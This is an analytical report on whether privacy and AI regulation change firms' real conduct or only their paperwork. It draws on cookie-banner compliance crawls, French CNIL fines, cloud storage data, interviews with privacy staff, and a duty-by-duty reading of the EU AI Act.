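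Sites could show consent banners worldwide or only in Europe at little cost, and some did each. Siegmann and Anderljung expected a similar split over the AI Act's chatbot notices. Because websites have nothing as expensive to duplicate as a training run, these studies don't test the model's other main prediction, that firms will apply changes made during training worldwide.

Most American firms kept the European terms of their privacy policies for Europeans, although the model predicts that firms will extend documents beyond Europe. The likely reason is that these policies promise rights to users, so a firm that extends them must also answer the resulting requests for access and deletion. An internal risk file creates no such obligation. AI firms are therefore most likely to extend the documents that commit them to the least, and worldwide use of the same paperwork is weak evidence that users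 outside Europe are getting the same treatment.

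## Measurements of whether consent notices do what they say

When a website shows a "reject" button, its owner implies that pressing it will stop the tracking. Researchers can press the button and test whether it does. Most other signs of compliance are harder to check because the documents stay inside the firm or describe work that outsiders can't observe.

### What valid consent requires, and how a crawler tests it

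Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a box ticked in advance doesn't count as consent. A task force of European regulators added in 2023 that doing nothing doesn't count either. It also objected to banners that let people accept immediately but make them search through settings to refuse.

Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, tested whether 97,090 sites popular in 15 countries under the GDPR or its British version met these requirements. Their crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, ran from German internet addresses and looked on each site for a box that mentioned cookies. A machine-learning model then sorted the buttons into types such as "accept", "reject" and "close".

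The crawler pressed one button, browsed a few more pages on the site and recorded the cookies. It then cleared the browser and repeated the visit for each remaining button, and once without pressing anything. A second model classified which cookies were for analytics or advertising. To avoid false accusations, the researchers counted a site as tracking only if it set at least two of these cookies.

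| What the crawler found | Sites it could check | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking cookies but no notice | 64,828 with tracking cookies | 32.0% |
| No "reject" button | 33,431 with an "accept" button | 56.7% |
| Tracking cookies before any click | 48,843 with a notice | 73.4% |
| Tracking cookies after "reject" | 16,231 with a "reject" button | 65.4% |
| Tracking cookies after "close" | 4,974 with a "close" button | 77.5% |

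Of the sites that the crawler visited successfully, 72.2 per cent had at least one apparent violation. The researchers also checked 500 sites by hand. The crawler had detected 49 of the 78 sites that tracked visitors after a refusal and had wrongly flagged five others, so its counts are more likely to be too low than too high. Only 16 per cent of the sites that tracked visitors after a refusal claimed a "legitimate interest" in doing so, which is a separate legal ground under the GDPR. The regulators' task force rejects that defence for cookies.

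Popular sites were more likely to show a consent notice but also more likely to ignore a refusal. Among sites in each country's top 1,000 that set tracking cookies, 24 per cent had no notice, compared with 56 per cent in the least popular group tested. But 70 per cent of the top sites with a "reject" button tracked visitors who pressed it, compared with 57 per cent in the least popular group. Bouhoula and colleagues call this "a façade of compliance". Carelessness could also explain it, since a big site may have more suppliers' trackers to switch off. Either way, on the kind of site that multinational firms tend to run, the banner is a poor guide to whether the site honours a refusal.

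An earlier study, *Do Cookie Banners Respect My Choice?* (Matte and colleagues, 2020), checked the record of the visitor's choice on sites that use an advertising-industry standard for storing it. It found that 5 per cent of the sites ignored a refusal. Bouhoula and colleagues looked for tracking cookies on sites using the same standard and found them after a refusal on 82 per cent. The samples and years differ, but many of these sites may have recorded the refusal correctly and tracked the visitor anyway.

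### How much tracking a refusal prevents

A site that fails Bouhoula's test may still track much less after a refusal than after consent. Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, counted requests to trackers in a crawl from Britain in May 2026. Sites with a notice made an average of 43 tracker requests before any click, 219 after "accept" and 45 after "reject".

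The crawler managed both to accept and to refuse tracking on 590 sites. On 451 of these, about three-quarters, there were fewer tracker requests after a refusal than after acceptance, so the refuse button did more than meet a formal requirement. Refusing brought no reduction on the other 139, although some of those sites may have had few trackers to begin with, and the number of requests can vary between visits.

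These results are compatible with the crawl by Bouhoula and colleagues. Refusing consent usually prevents the extra tracking that accepting would start, but it often doesn't stop tracking that began when the page opened. Not all of that tracking is illegal. Since February 2026, British law has let sites use some analytics cookies without consent if they explain the cookies and let visitors opt out.

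Crawlers that start with an empty browser also miss some of the tracking that ordinary users encounter. Suppose someone accepts cookies on a shopping site, and an advertising company stores an identifying number in the browser. The person then opens a news site that contains an image from the same company. The browser sends the number back to the company when it fetches the image, before the person has responded to the news site's banner. The news site has set no new cookie, so it passes a test that checks only for new cookies.

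*Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (Rasaii, Dao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Its crawler accepted the banners on half of a list of 20,000 sites, then visited the other half with the same browser profile. About half of the sites whose banners offered a way to refuse sent trackers at least one cookie from the earlier visits before the crawler had made a choice. Pressing "reject" made no immediate difference, though on average a quarter of these cookies were no longer sent once the page was reloaded. A working "reject" button on one site therefore gives limited protection to someone who has pressed "accept" on another.

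### Notices came quickly and reject buttons slowly

In 2018 notices spread within months. Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, followed the 500 most popular sites in each of the 28 countries then in the EU. The share with a cookie notice rose from 46.1 per cent in January to 62.1 per cent after the GDPR took effect in May. The use of tracking did not change significantly. Of 6,759 sites, 147 stopped using tracking software and 37 began to ask for explicit consent before turning it on. (Peukert and colleagues did find a small fall in tracking that year, but with a sample 16 times as large.)

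In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular British sites that used consent software from five vendors. Only 11.8 per cent complied with the law, according to Bouhoula and colleagues' summary of the study. Nouwens and colleagues also ran an experiment, cited by Rasaii and colleagues, in which removing the opt-out button from a banner's first screen raised the consent rate by about 23 percentage points. Site owners who earn money from tracking therefore had a good reason to leave the button out.

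Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, tracked compliance on 11,364 sites in the 27 EU countries plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. They took up to 500 sites per country, all with national web addresses such as .fr or .de. They replayed archived copies of each site from 25 dates between September 2018 and September 2024, and examined them with an extended version of Bouhoula's crawler.

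The crawler detected a banner on 2,479 of the sites throughout the six years. In September 2018, 73 of these sites (2.94 per cent) offered both "accept" and "reject". By September 2024, 760 did (30.66 per cent). Dimova and colleagues found that the number grew fastest during 2022 and from December 2023 to the end of the study.

That is a large improvement on a low base, but about seven in ten banners still had no detectable way to refuse. The study counts a "reject" option on any screen of the banner, including screens behind a settings link, so some of the 760 sites may have made refusing harder than accepting.

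The archives add some uncertainty. When Dimova and colleagues checked 500 sites by hand, they found that their method had caught only 53 per cent of the banners. The archived copies also show what American visitors saw, but a live comparison on 500 sites suggests that this matters less for sites with national web addresses. The crawler detected banners on 74 per cent of these when it connected from Europe and on 65 per cent when it connected from America. Missing banners would distort the trend only if they had changed differently from the rest.

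A more serious limit is that the study records whether a button exists but doesn't test whether it works. In Bouhoula's crawl, about 35 per cent of sites with a "reject" button set no tracking cookies after a refusal. If the buttons in this study worked as often, only about 11 per cent of the 2,479 sites would have offered a refusal that stopped tracking cookies in 2024. The samples differ, so this figure is rough, but it shows how much the 30.66 per cent could overstate the change in conduct.

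### Regulators and the French fines

Dimova and colleagues compared the share of banners that had a "reject" option in each country with what that country's regulator had done. They counted cookie cases in a public database and noted whether the regulator had published guidance on banners. The table shows nine of the 23 countries they compared.

| Country | Banners with "reject", September 2024 | Cookie cases | First guidance |
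|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 60.6% | 15 | 2020 |
| Austria | 44.4% | 19 | 2023 |
| Spain | 43.2% | 74 | 2019 |
| Slovakia | 42.7% | None listed | None listed |
| France | 42.0% | 43 | 2020 |
| Belgium | 31.0% | 34 | 2023 |
| Netherlands | 25.8% | 14 | 2019 |
| Poland | 20.3% | 2 | None listed |
| Lithuania | 14.1% | None listed | None listed |

Countries with more cases tended to have more "reject" buttons. The correlation was 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the number of cases statistically accounts for only about 18 per cent of the differences between countries. The correlation with guidance was stronger, at 0.62. In the 13 countries with guidance, an average of 38 per cent of banners had a "reject" option in 2024, compared with 24 per cent in the ten without. Neither correlation proves that regulators caused the difference, because a country whose public cares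 about privacy may have both an active regulator and site owners who are more willing to offer the option.

France gives better evidence because the timing of events there is known. At the end of December 2021 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. According to SCL's *French data protection regulator fines Google and Facebook*, the CNIL reasoned that people expect to get into a website quickly, so a slower refusal pushes them towards consent. DW's *France fines Google, Facebook over cookies* reports that the companies had three months to change their banners or face further fines of €100,000 a day.

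Dimova and colleagues found that 16 per cent more French sites had a "reject" option by March 2022, and that a further 22 per cent had added one by September. They had seen no similar jump after the CNIL published its recommendation on cookies in 2020, or when the grace period for following it ended in March 2021. Guidance alone seems to have done little in France, even though guidance had the stronger correlation across countries. Site owners may have learned what to change from the guidance but only changed it because of the fines.

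The CNIL's order covered only users in France, but Google changed its banner across the EU, and Meta, Facebook's owner, made similar changes outside France. This is a small example of firms extending a strict regulator's rule to countries where that regulator had no power. But those countries have the same underlying law as France, so the example is weak evidence of what the firms would do in Brazil or India.

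In July 2023 the CNIL closed its order against Google because the company had put a button for refusing cookies beside the one for accepting them. The CNIL did not rule on the rest of the new banner, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed CNIL investigation into Google cookies policy compliance with Data Protection Act*. Checking only for the button would encourage symbolic compliance, but the CNIL has since punished firms whose buttons didn't work. In 2025 it sanctioned 21 organisations over trackers, and CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) lists failure to respect a refusal or a withdrawal of consent among the reasons. The largest fines were €325 million for Google and €150 million for the clothing retailer SHEIN. SHEIN's site had a "Reject all" button that did not stop new cookies, according to Cookie Information, a company that sells consent software.

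These cases can take years. In December 2019 the Austrian campaign group noyb complained about the French site of the magazine *Vanity Fair*. In 2023 inspectors pressed "refuse all" on the site and still found cookies that required consent, according to PPC Land's *CNIL fines Vanity Fair publisher €750,000 for cookie violations*. The CNIL fined the publisher in November 2025, almost six years after the complaint.

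The telecoms company Orange changed faster once it faced an order. In November 2024 the CNIL fined it €50 million, mainly for showing advertisements among users' emails without their consent, and ordered it to stop using cookies after visitors withdrew consent. MLex's *Orange can use clients' cookies after French privacy watchdog lifts injunction* (2025) reports that the CNIL lifted the order ten months later, after Orange had proved that its site no longer read or wrote cookies once visitors withdrew consent. The CNIL demanded and got evidence of what the site did, but only from one company that it had already investigated.

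### The companies that sell banners

Many site owners rent their banners from vendors of consent software, such as OneTrust and Cookiebot. Dimova and colleagues found vendors' software on 11.6 per cent of the sites they studied in 2018 and 40.3 per cent in 2024, when three products had 62 per cent of the market. A vendor that made a "reject" button compulsory could have changed thousands of sites at once.

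In 2024, 55 per cent of Cookiebot's banners and 49 per cent of OneTrust's had a "reject" option, compared with 27 per cent of banners on sites that used no vendor and 13 per cent for a free product called Cookies Consent. Dimova and colleagues conclude that site owners made most of the improvements, because "reject" options spread at similar times on sites with and without a vendor. If vendors had led the change, nearly all of a vendor's banners should have changed together, and no major vendor's did.

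A campaign against OneTrust's customers supports the same conclusion. In May 2021 noyb sent complaints to 500 sites that used OneTrust, and by August, 42 per cent of them had fixed the problems it raised. The share of OneTrust banners with a "reject" option rose from 33 per cent in March 2021 to 47 per cent in December 2022. Because noyb wrote to the site owners, the pressure fell on them rather than on OneTrust.

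Still, vendors may have had more influence than Dimova and colleagues allow. Cookiebot's banners improved most between June 2020 and December 2021, before the general rise, possibly because Cookiebot changed its default settings. Site owners who already intended to comply may also have been more likely to choose Cookiebot. The archived pages don't show whether the vendor or the customer chose each setting.

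Vendors' incentives help explain why they did so little. Regulators usually act against the site owner, and the owner often wants as many visitors as possible to accept. Some vendors therefore sell tools that test different banners and show which gets the most consent. According to *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe* (Tang, Bui and Shin, 2025), owners can also use vendors' location tools to hide "Reject All" in some regions.

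In October 2024, Tang and colleagues tested whether refusing cookies worked on sites that used OneTrust or Cookiebot. When they visited from Ireland, 86 per cent of the sites set at least one cookie they had rejected. From the seven other places they tested, including Singapore, South Africa and California, the figure was between 81 and 88 per cent. This test is stricter than Bouhoula's, because a single rejected cookie in any of ten visits counts as a failure. But refusals failed about as often in all eight places, so people outside Europe who were given a way to refuse had about the same unreliable control as Europeans.

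The failures often had mundane causes. The software can block a tracker only if the site's developer has labelled the tracker's code correctly and loaded the consent software first. If a developer adds a new advertising tool and forgets the label, the tool can still track people who click "reject". The vendor's scanner may also miss trackers that load only with certain content, such as an embedded video. So a company can buy a compliance product in good faith and still track people who refuse, because nobody checks the result.

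### What else could explain the improvement

Notices spread within months of the GDPR, but "reject" buttons took about four years to become even moderately common. There is little evidence that the buttons now work better. Bouhoula and colleagues found tracking after a refusal on 55 per cent of sites using Cookiebot. An earlier team had found it on 66 per cent about two years before, which suggests slow improvement if the samples are comparable. Tang and colleagues suspect that violations are becoming more common, but they compare studies that used different methods.

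Enforcement is a plausible cause of the spread of "reject" buttons, and the French jump in 2022 is the best evidence for it. But the fines on Google and Facebook weren't the only pressure at the time. Data Protection Report's *Rejecting cookies should be as easy as accepting cookies* (2022) notes that the CNIL had already sent formal notices to more than 90 organisations. noyb was also filing hundreds of complaints across Europe. Site owners may also have copied Google's new banner because it had become familiar. One of the study's five authors, Vincent Toubiana, works for the CNIL, which has an interest in showing that its fines worked.

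Slovakia's improvement is harder to explain by enforcement. Its banners improved at about the same times as France's, although Dimova and colleagues list no cookie cases or guidance from its regulator. They suggest a spillover from countries with more active regulators, but a cause common to all of Europe, such as growing public concern about privacy, would produce the same pattern. The second surge, which began in early 2024, was larger than the one in 2022 and has no obvious trigger. Dimova and colleagues mention guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators issued jointly in October 2023, but can't confirm that these caused it.

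## Company records and interviews on what the rules changed inside firms

A web crawler can record which trackers a page contacts, but not how much data the company keeps afterwards or who decided to keep it. Billing records from cloud-computing providers help measure the amount of data but don't explain why the company keeps it. Interviews with staff can help explain who made that decision and why, though the answers depend on what people are willing to say about their own work and their colleagues'.

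### How much data European firms stored

Many firms rent storage and computing power from a cloud provider, which records their use for billing. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, obtained these records from one of the largest providers. They compared storage by about 16,000 firms in the EU, including Britain, with storage by about 16,000 American firms from July 2015 to March 2020. They matched each European firm with American firms in the same industry that had used the cloud about as much before the GDPR.

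| Change at EU firms relative to US firms | First year of the GDPR | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Data stored | −12.9% | −25.7% |
| Computing used | −7.8% | −15.4% |
| Data stored per unit of computing | −7.2% | −13.1% |

(These are differences in logarithms, which slightly overstate large falls. The exact equivalent of the 25.7 per cent is about 23 per cent.)

The two groups had followed similar trends before the law. The amount of data European firms stored may still have grown each year afterwards, but more slowly than at American firms. The gap appeared in every industry group and was widest in manufacturing, so cookie banners alone don't explain it.

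Demirer and colleagues considered whether European firms had moved their data elsewhere. They found similar results for firms that used no other cloud provider and for start-ups, which rarely have their own servers. They also doubt that firms just deleted files they never used, because computing fell too. Slower business growth in Europe could have reduced both storage and computing, but it wouldn't obviously explain why storage fell more.

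The study's evidence about enforcement is weak. Storage fell by a further 6.3 percentage points in countries with stricter regulators, but that difference could be due to chance, and the strictness ranking comes from a 2008 survey of firms' perceptions.

The researchers also left out multinational firms, which they identified by their use of data centres on both sides of the Atlantic. This made the comparison cleaner, because only some of a multinational's data falls under the GDPR. But without multinationals, the study can't show whether a firm that cut its storage in Europe did the same in America. The results are evidence only that the GDPR changed conduct where it applied.

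### Why less data is not the same as safer data

Storing less data may protect people, because a company can't leak a passport scan it doesn't have. But the billing records show only how many gigabytes a company stores, not what is in them. Suppose a retailer keeps 10 terabytes of product videos and a 2-gigabyte file of customers' addresses and card numbers. If it deleted a third of the videos, its storage would fall by more than the average in the study, but no customer would be safer. Its storage would fall by only 0.02 per cent if it deleted the customer file, even though that would remove most of the danger.

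The records don't show whether a firm encrypts its files or who can open them. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of using data by 22 per cent on average, including security measures, record-keeping and the risk of penalties. Part of that increase may have paid for better protection of the data firms kept, but the estimate doesn't separate spending on encryption from spending on paperwork.

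Totals can also hide changes for particular people. Yun (2024), in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, describes a study by Aridor, Che and Salz of an online travel company's data. The number of cookies fell by 12.5 per cent after the GDPR as some people opted out, but the share of the remaining consumers whom the company could track persistently rose by 8 per cent.

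### Data breaches before and after 2018

A breach, in which personal data is stolen or exposed, is closer to the harm the law is meant to prevent. But counts of reported breaches can mislead, as workplace injury logs can after an inspection, because the GDPR requires firms to report breaches promptly. In an invented example, firms suffer 100 breaches in 2017 and report 20 of them. In 2019 they suffer 80 and report 64. Reports more than triple, although breaches fall by a fifth.

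Yun reviewed 31 empirical studies of the GDPR and concluded that it modestly improved data protection but reduced start-up activity and innovation and increased market concentration. Yun's examples of what the studies measured include data collection, tracking, profits and venture capital, but not breaches, and a drop in data collection doesn't show that less data was stolen.

The amount of data a firm stores and the documents it writes may reveal little about its risk of a breach. Saha, Stäcker and colleagues (2026), in *From Lines of Code to Lines of Policy*, cite a Polish case in which a mistake during a move to a new platform exposed students' data online. In another case, developers accidentally stored passwords as plain text and someone stole them. Both faults were in the software, so a regulator reading the privacy policy would not have found them.

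A better comparison would use the same method before and after 2018 to count breaches that outsiders discovered, for example by finding stolen records offered for sale. It would also need to include similar firms not subject to the GDPR, because criminals' methods changed over those years.

### Two accounts of privacy officers

Large companies often have a chief privacy officer, responsible for how the company handles personal data. Researchers have disagreed about how much these officers can change. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan gave the more hopeful account in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), a book about American and European companies. According to *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020), they interviewed leading privacy officers at multinational firms, who treated legal rules as a minimum and used their own judgement to fill gaps in the law. Several of the Americans described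 themselves as stewards of other people's data, and some saw their main task as keeping the trust of customers and employees.

Waldman, an American legal scholar and sociologist, gives a much bleaker account, based on interviews with engineers, privacy staff, lawyers and companies that sell compliance services. Waldman argues that symbols of compliance are replacing protection in privacy law, as Edelman described in employment law. In Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), Waldman calls privacy policies, impact assessments, training, audits and paper trails "really just window dressing".

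Waldman's explanation, like Edelman's, starts with vague rules. For example, the GDPR requires privacy "by design and by default" but gives little detail about what a designer must do. Companies therefore decide what the rule means long before a court does, and their advisers often present it as a risk to the company. Waldman cites a trade journal article that acknowledged that the GDPR addresses risks to users, but was mostly about how impact assessments could reduce a company's exposure to fines.

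Outside suppliers make it easier to separate compliance work from product design. Some consultants offer to interpret the GDPR for a company, design and monitor its compliance programme, or even act as its head of privacy. Software can produce many of the records. A company could then have a full set of documents even if the people designing its product had hardly taken part.

The engineers Waldman interviewed often made privacy decisions case by case and put speed and efficiency first. Some said they understood that privacy mattered but that it was "not my job", according to *Digging deeper into privacy on the ground*, an article from the IAPP, the main association of privacy professionals. Waldman accepts that many privacy staff work hard to protect consumers. Waldman's later book, *Industry Unbound*, draws on nearly four years of interviews, surveys and observation. According to a review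 in the legal journal Jotwell, the book describes companies that employ well-meaning privacy staff but limit their influence and use their work for the company's own ends.

### Why the two accounts differ

Much of the disagreement may come from whom the researchers asked. Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers with a reputation as leaders in their field, who probably had more influence than most. A senior officer can also honestly describe a strong company policy that never reaches the people writing code. Waldman (2018) offers roughly this explanation in *Designing Without Privacy*, arguing that company structure and engineers' own habits and training stop the officers' ideas from spreading. Waldman concludes that Bamberger and Mulligan's account was "not yet fully realized".

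Waldman's sample had its own biases, because Waldman met many interviewees at privacy conferences and found others through earlier interviewees, though some recruitment was closer to random. To guard against flattering answers, Waldman also read trade journals and attended webinars. Those sources show how the profession talks about privacy, which is only indirect evidence of what its products do.

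The timing of the research also matters. Bamberger and Mulligan published before the GDPR applied, while Waldman did much of the research for the 2020 article between 2017 and 2019, as companies were adapting to the law's requirements for impact assessments and records of data processing. The GDPR also made many companies appoint a data protection officer. Companies that created such a post voluntarily may have given it more authority than companies that had to create one. In December 2018, Waldman found about 47,000 people on LinkedIn with senior or mid-level privacy jobs, too many for a handful of leading officers to represent.

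In both accounts, open-ended rules leave privacy staff with a lot of discretion. Whether they use it to protect customers or only the company may depend on what the company stands to lose, as the inspection model would predict. An active regulator can strengthen a privacy officer's argument within the company. Waldman reports that American privacy staff studied the FTC's settlements almost like case law, but the agency brought only about ten privacy cases a year.

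The two studies differ in both sample and period, so they can't show which mattered more. Neither tested the companies' products to check the interviews. A stronger study would interview the privacy officer and the engineers at the same company, then examine what its software does with personal data.

### What software developers say about their lawyers

More recent interviews show both patterns, sometimes within one company. Saha and colleagues interviewed 15 software developers in Germany, Britain, Italy, Poland and Portugal about keeping privacy policies consistent with their software. Several thought their employers cared more about a policy that looked faultless than one that was accurate. A software architect at a large British media company said the lawyers' main motive was to protect the business, not the user. Some developers said nobody would notice a mismatch unless they raised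 it themselves.

But lawyers and data protection officers had changed products as well as documents. A developer at a large German property company said that the legal team sometimes advised strongly against an outside tool that the developers had seen no problem with, and the developers then looked for another. At a British company that makes personnel software, an architect turned new legal requirements into changes throughout the system and tested those changes to prove to a client that they worked.

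Lack of skill can produce the same gap as lack of interest. Saha and colleagues cite earlier research in which most professional developers wrote software that broke the GDPR even when their task involved privacy. Some companies now employ "privacy engineers" to connect the two kinds of work, but their duties and place in the company vary widely. Samarin, Narla and colleagues (2025) found this variation when they interviewed 27 privacy engineers in the United States.

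Eleven of the 15 developers came from an online recruitment platform, and only those who knew that their software needed a privacy policy could take part. The study therefore excludes developers who had never thought about the matter and may make companies look more attentive than they are.

### What companies said about the AI Act

For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) held 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. They spoke to start-ups, large companies, trade associations and civil society groups in fields including banking, healthcare, manufacturing and legal services.

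Companies complained most consistently about documentation, often because other laws already required similar work. The online bank N26 estimated that the AI Act's conformity assessment overlaps 90 per cent with part of Germany's risk-management rules for banks. Tiplu, which makes medical software, said rules on medical devices already implied much of what the Act requires on data quality and risk. The software company SAP expected to report the same incident under several laws. A manager at Jungheinrich, which makes forklifts, worried more about keeping the "20 or 50 required documents" up to date than about writing them.

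If N26 is right that it already does most of what the AI Act requires, those requirements would produce only fairly harmless paper compliance at the bank. The Act could still change conduct through its remaining requirements. Tiplu named human oversight as the only really new one, and N26 suggested adding it to the existing banking rules instead of duplicating everything else. But a company can carry out two laws badly even if they overlap almost completely, and an interview with its compliance staff is unlikely to reveal that.

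Interviewees also liked much about the Act. SAP preferred one European law to 27 national ones. Others welcomed the bans, the idea of stricter rules for riskier uses, and the prospect of greater public trust. Civil society groups largely defended the Act but complained that companies would have to publish too little of their documentation for outsiders to check it.

Some companies described changes that went beyond documents. Empion, which makes recruitment software, said it had analysed risks, validated its systems and built testing and transparency into their design. The same interviewee said documentation had always been part of good engineering there, so it's hard to know how much of this work the law caused. Other companies avoided high-risk AI altogether, a change in conduct that may prevent harm but also loses any benefits the products would have had.

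Some firms also showed signs of symbolic compliance. Hacker and colleagues describe firms that delayed full compliance until there were authorities to enforce the law, and others that described their products in ways that made them seem less exposed to it. The interviewee from Empion complained that companies taking the Act seriously were at a disadvantage because others ignored it. Customers had begun to ask about compliance, but sometimes in terms too vague to test. Tiplu reported tenders that required a product to meet all present and future legal requirements that might apply, which a supplier can agree to without changing anything.

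These accounts warrant some skepticism. The companies had reason to stress the burden, since the Commission was preparing to simplify the Act and proposed its changes that November. The German AI Association, which represents the industry, supported the study. Interviewees mostly described preparations for high-risk duties that still don't apply. Although some of the companies operate worldwide, their complaints about duplication are little evidence of whether they would give customers outside Europe the same safeguards.

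### Does documentation take time from safety work?

Several interviewees believed that complying with the Act takes time from other work. One industrial engineering company told Hacker and colleagues that it was putting more and more staff and consultants into compliance, "resources that actually add no real value". A compliance manager at Tiplu had worked with a machine-learning developer for about a year and a half to translate the Act into internal processes. A small legal technology firm had added an extra round of legal review to its development work. None of these interviewees said whether their companies tested products less as a result.

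Saha and colleagues report that a healthcare developer said compliance procedures had slowed software releases, including repairs to minor security weaknesses. The developers and compliance staff agreed to relax some documentation requirements and to stop retesting the whole app before every small repair. Patients then got repairs sooner, but with a greater chance that a repair introduced a new fault. Both the documentation and the full test had delayed safety work, although the full test was itself a safety measure.

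Legal uncertainty can also lead a cautious firm to document its concern about bias without testing for it. To find out whether a hiring tool treats ethnic groups differently, a company usually needs to know each applicant's ethnicity, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, told Hacker and colleagues that its members didn't know how to reconcile those restrictions with the AI Act's requirements on bias.

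In their cloud study, Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR raised firms' variable production costs by about 0.1 per cent in manufacturing and 0.6 per cent in software. Such small average increases make it less likely that the law forced most firms to cut back heavily on other work. But the estimate leaves out fixed costs, such as a data protection officer's salary, which burden small firms most. It also doesn't show how such rules affect AI companies, whose documentation may need the same few specialists who test their models.

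To measure whether paperwork displaces safety work, a researcher would need records of staff time from before and after a rule applied. Suppose a company's engineers spend 4,000 hours a year on testing, and a new law adds 1,000 hours of documentation. If testing falls to 3,000 hours, the documentation has displaced safety work. If the company hires someone to write the documents and testing stays at 4,000 hours, its owners pay for the paperwork without any loss to users. Even good time records could mislead, because an engineer who discovers a dangerous fault while writing a risk file may record the whole afternoon as documentation.

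## Which duties in AI law can be met on paper

The companies that Hacker and colleagues interviewed complained mostly about documentation, but a few had also tested and redesigned their products. The law's text helps explain both, because some duties require only a document, while others require testing or changing the product. The text shows what compliance would involve, but not whether any firm complies.

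### The AI Act's duties by level

The table shows the most demanding level each of the AI Act's main duties reaches. A duty counts as reaching conduct if meeting it requires a firm to test the product, change it or keep it off the market.

| Duty | Level reached | What someone must do besides writing |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | Conduct | Keep the system off the market, or stop using it in the banned way |
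| Risk management (9) | Conduct | Test the system and reduce its risks through design |
| Data quality (10) | Conduct | Look for bias in the data and correct it |
| Technical documentation (11) | Documents | Nothing |
| Logs (12) | Conduct | Build automatic logging into the product |
| Instructions for users (13) | Mostly documents | Make the output clear enough to interpret |
| Human oversight (14) | Conduct | Build the product so that a person can override it |
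| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15) | Conduct | Reach an "appropriate" level of each |
| Quality management (17) | Procedures | Set up a system for design, testing and record-keeping |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (27) | Documents | Send the results to the authority |
| All general-purpose models (53) | Mostly documents | Respect copyright holders' opt-outs |
| Models with systemic risk (55) | Conduct | Test the model by attacking it, and reduce the risks found |
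| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Conduct | Evaluate models, and hold back any whose risks are unacceptable |
| Commitment 8 of that chapter | Procedures | Give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money and computing power |

None of these duties regulates outcomes. For example, the Act sets no limit on how many suitable applicants a hiring tool may reject, and a single limit could hardly suit every use the Act covers.

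The European Union's new ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images comes closest to a duty that cannot be met on paper. It also covers generators not intended for this purpose, if they foreseeably make such images and lack adequate safeguards. The preamble to the amending regulation suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. It counts such measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. An inspector could check this in an afternoon by typing in requests, and good paperwork would not protect a firm whose generator kept producing the images.

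The same amendment also made the duty in Article 4 easier to meet on paper. Firms used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they need only take measures to support that understanding, because legislators thought the old duty was too heavy for small companies. A firm can probably comply by offering a course, whether or not its staff learn from it.

Whether a duty can be met on paper also depends on how an inspector checks it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) lists ways to verify each requirement and sorts them into controls, which examine processes and safeguards, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. All seven of its checks on human oversight are controls, while five of the seven on robustness and safety are tests. But one of the oversight checks is whether an operator can take over from the system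 at any time, which an inspector could verify either by reading about the override button or by pressing it.

### The hiring tool's file

In the running example, the software wrongly rejects 40 of 200 suitable applicants. The vendor's risk file records that the software underrates people with career gaps, and the file lists human review as the remedy.

That file probably wouldn't satisfy the AI Act. *Article 9*, reproduced by the European Commission, requires the vendor to first eliminate or reduce a risk through design, as far as technically feasible. Controls such as human review are for risks the vendor can't eliminate this way. If retraining the tool would remove the bias, the vendor has to retrain it.

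The vendor must also test the tool before selling it, against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. But the vendor chooses the thresholds. The tool rejects 20 per cent of suitable applicants, so it passes unchanged if the vendor sets the limit at 25 per cent and fails if the limit is 10 per cent. Article 9 requires thresholds that are "appropriate" to the tool's purpose and a remaining risk that is "judged to be acceptable", but gives no figure for either. Fixing the threshold beforehand stops the vendor from choosing one to suit the official test result, though it could still run an informal test first.

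The table goes through the rest of the file.

| Part of the file | Must someone test or change the tool? |
|---|---|
| List of foreseeable risks | No, though a good list usually needs some testing |
| Review of the training data | Yes, test the data for bias and correct it |
| Results against the thresholds | Yes, test |
| Remedy for the bias against career gaps | Yes, change the tool if feasible |
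| Description of the logs | Yes, build them in |
| Description of human oversight | Yes, let recruiters override a rejection |
| Accuracy figures in the instructions | Yes, test |
| Description of quality management | No |
| Declaration of conformity, CE mark and entry in the EU database | No |
| Plan for monitoring after sale | Yes, collect data on how the tool performs in use |

A vendor that did all this honestly would have a better tool. The weakest point is the employer's oversight. The Act requires employers to assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, but it doesn't require recruiters to open each rejected application. If the vendor supplies an override button and nobody uses it, the 25 applicants whom attentive recruiters would have let through are still rejected.

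The fundamental rights impact assessment might make an employer think about this, but most private employers don't have to do one. It mainly covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers. A city council that used the tool would have to describe the people affected, the risks to them and its plans for oversight. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is consulting on a template for the assessment, and that the template will become an automated tool. Under the summer's amendment, the council can also refer to sections of its existing data protection assessment. This avoids duplicate work but makes it easier to finish the assessment without learning anything new.

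The amendment does remove one obstacle to testing. The small technology firms in the earlier interviews didn't know whether they could lawfully use data on ethnicity to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems already had permission to use such data, and a new Article 4a extends it to the employers and other organisations that use those systems, and to other AI systems and models. The data may be used only where strictly necessary and with strict safeguards. Vendors can rely on the article now, while they prepare for the high-risk rules.

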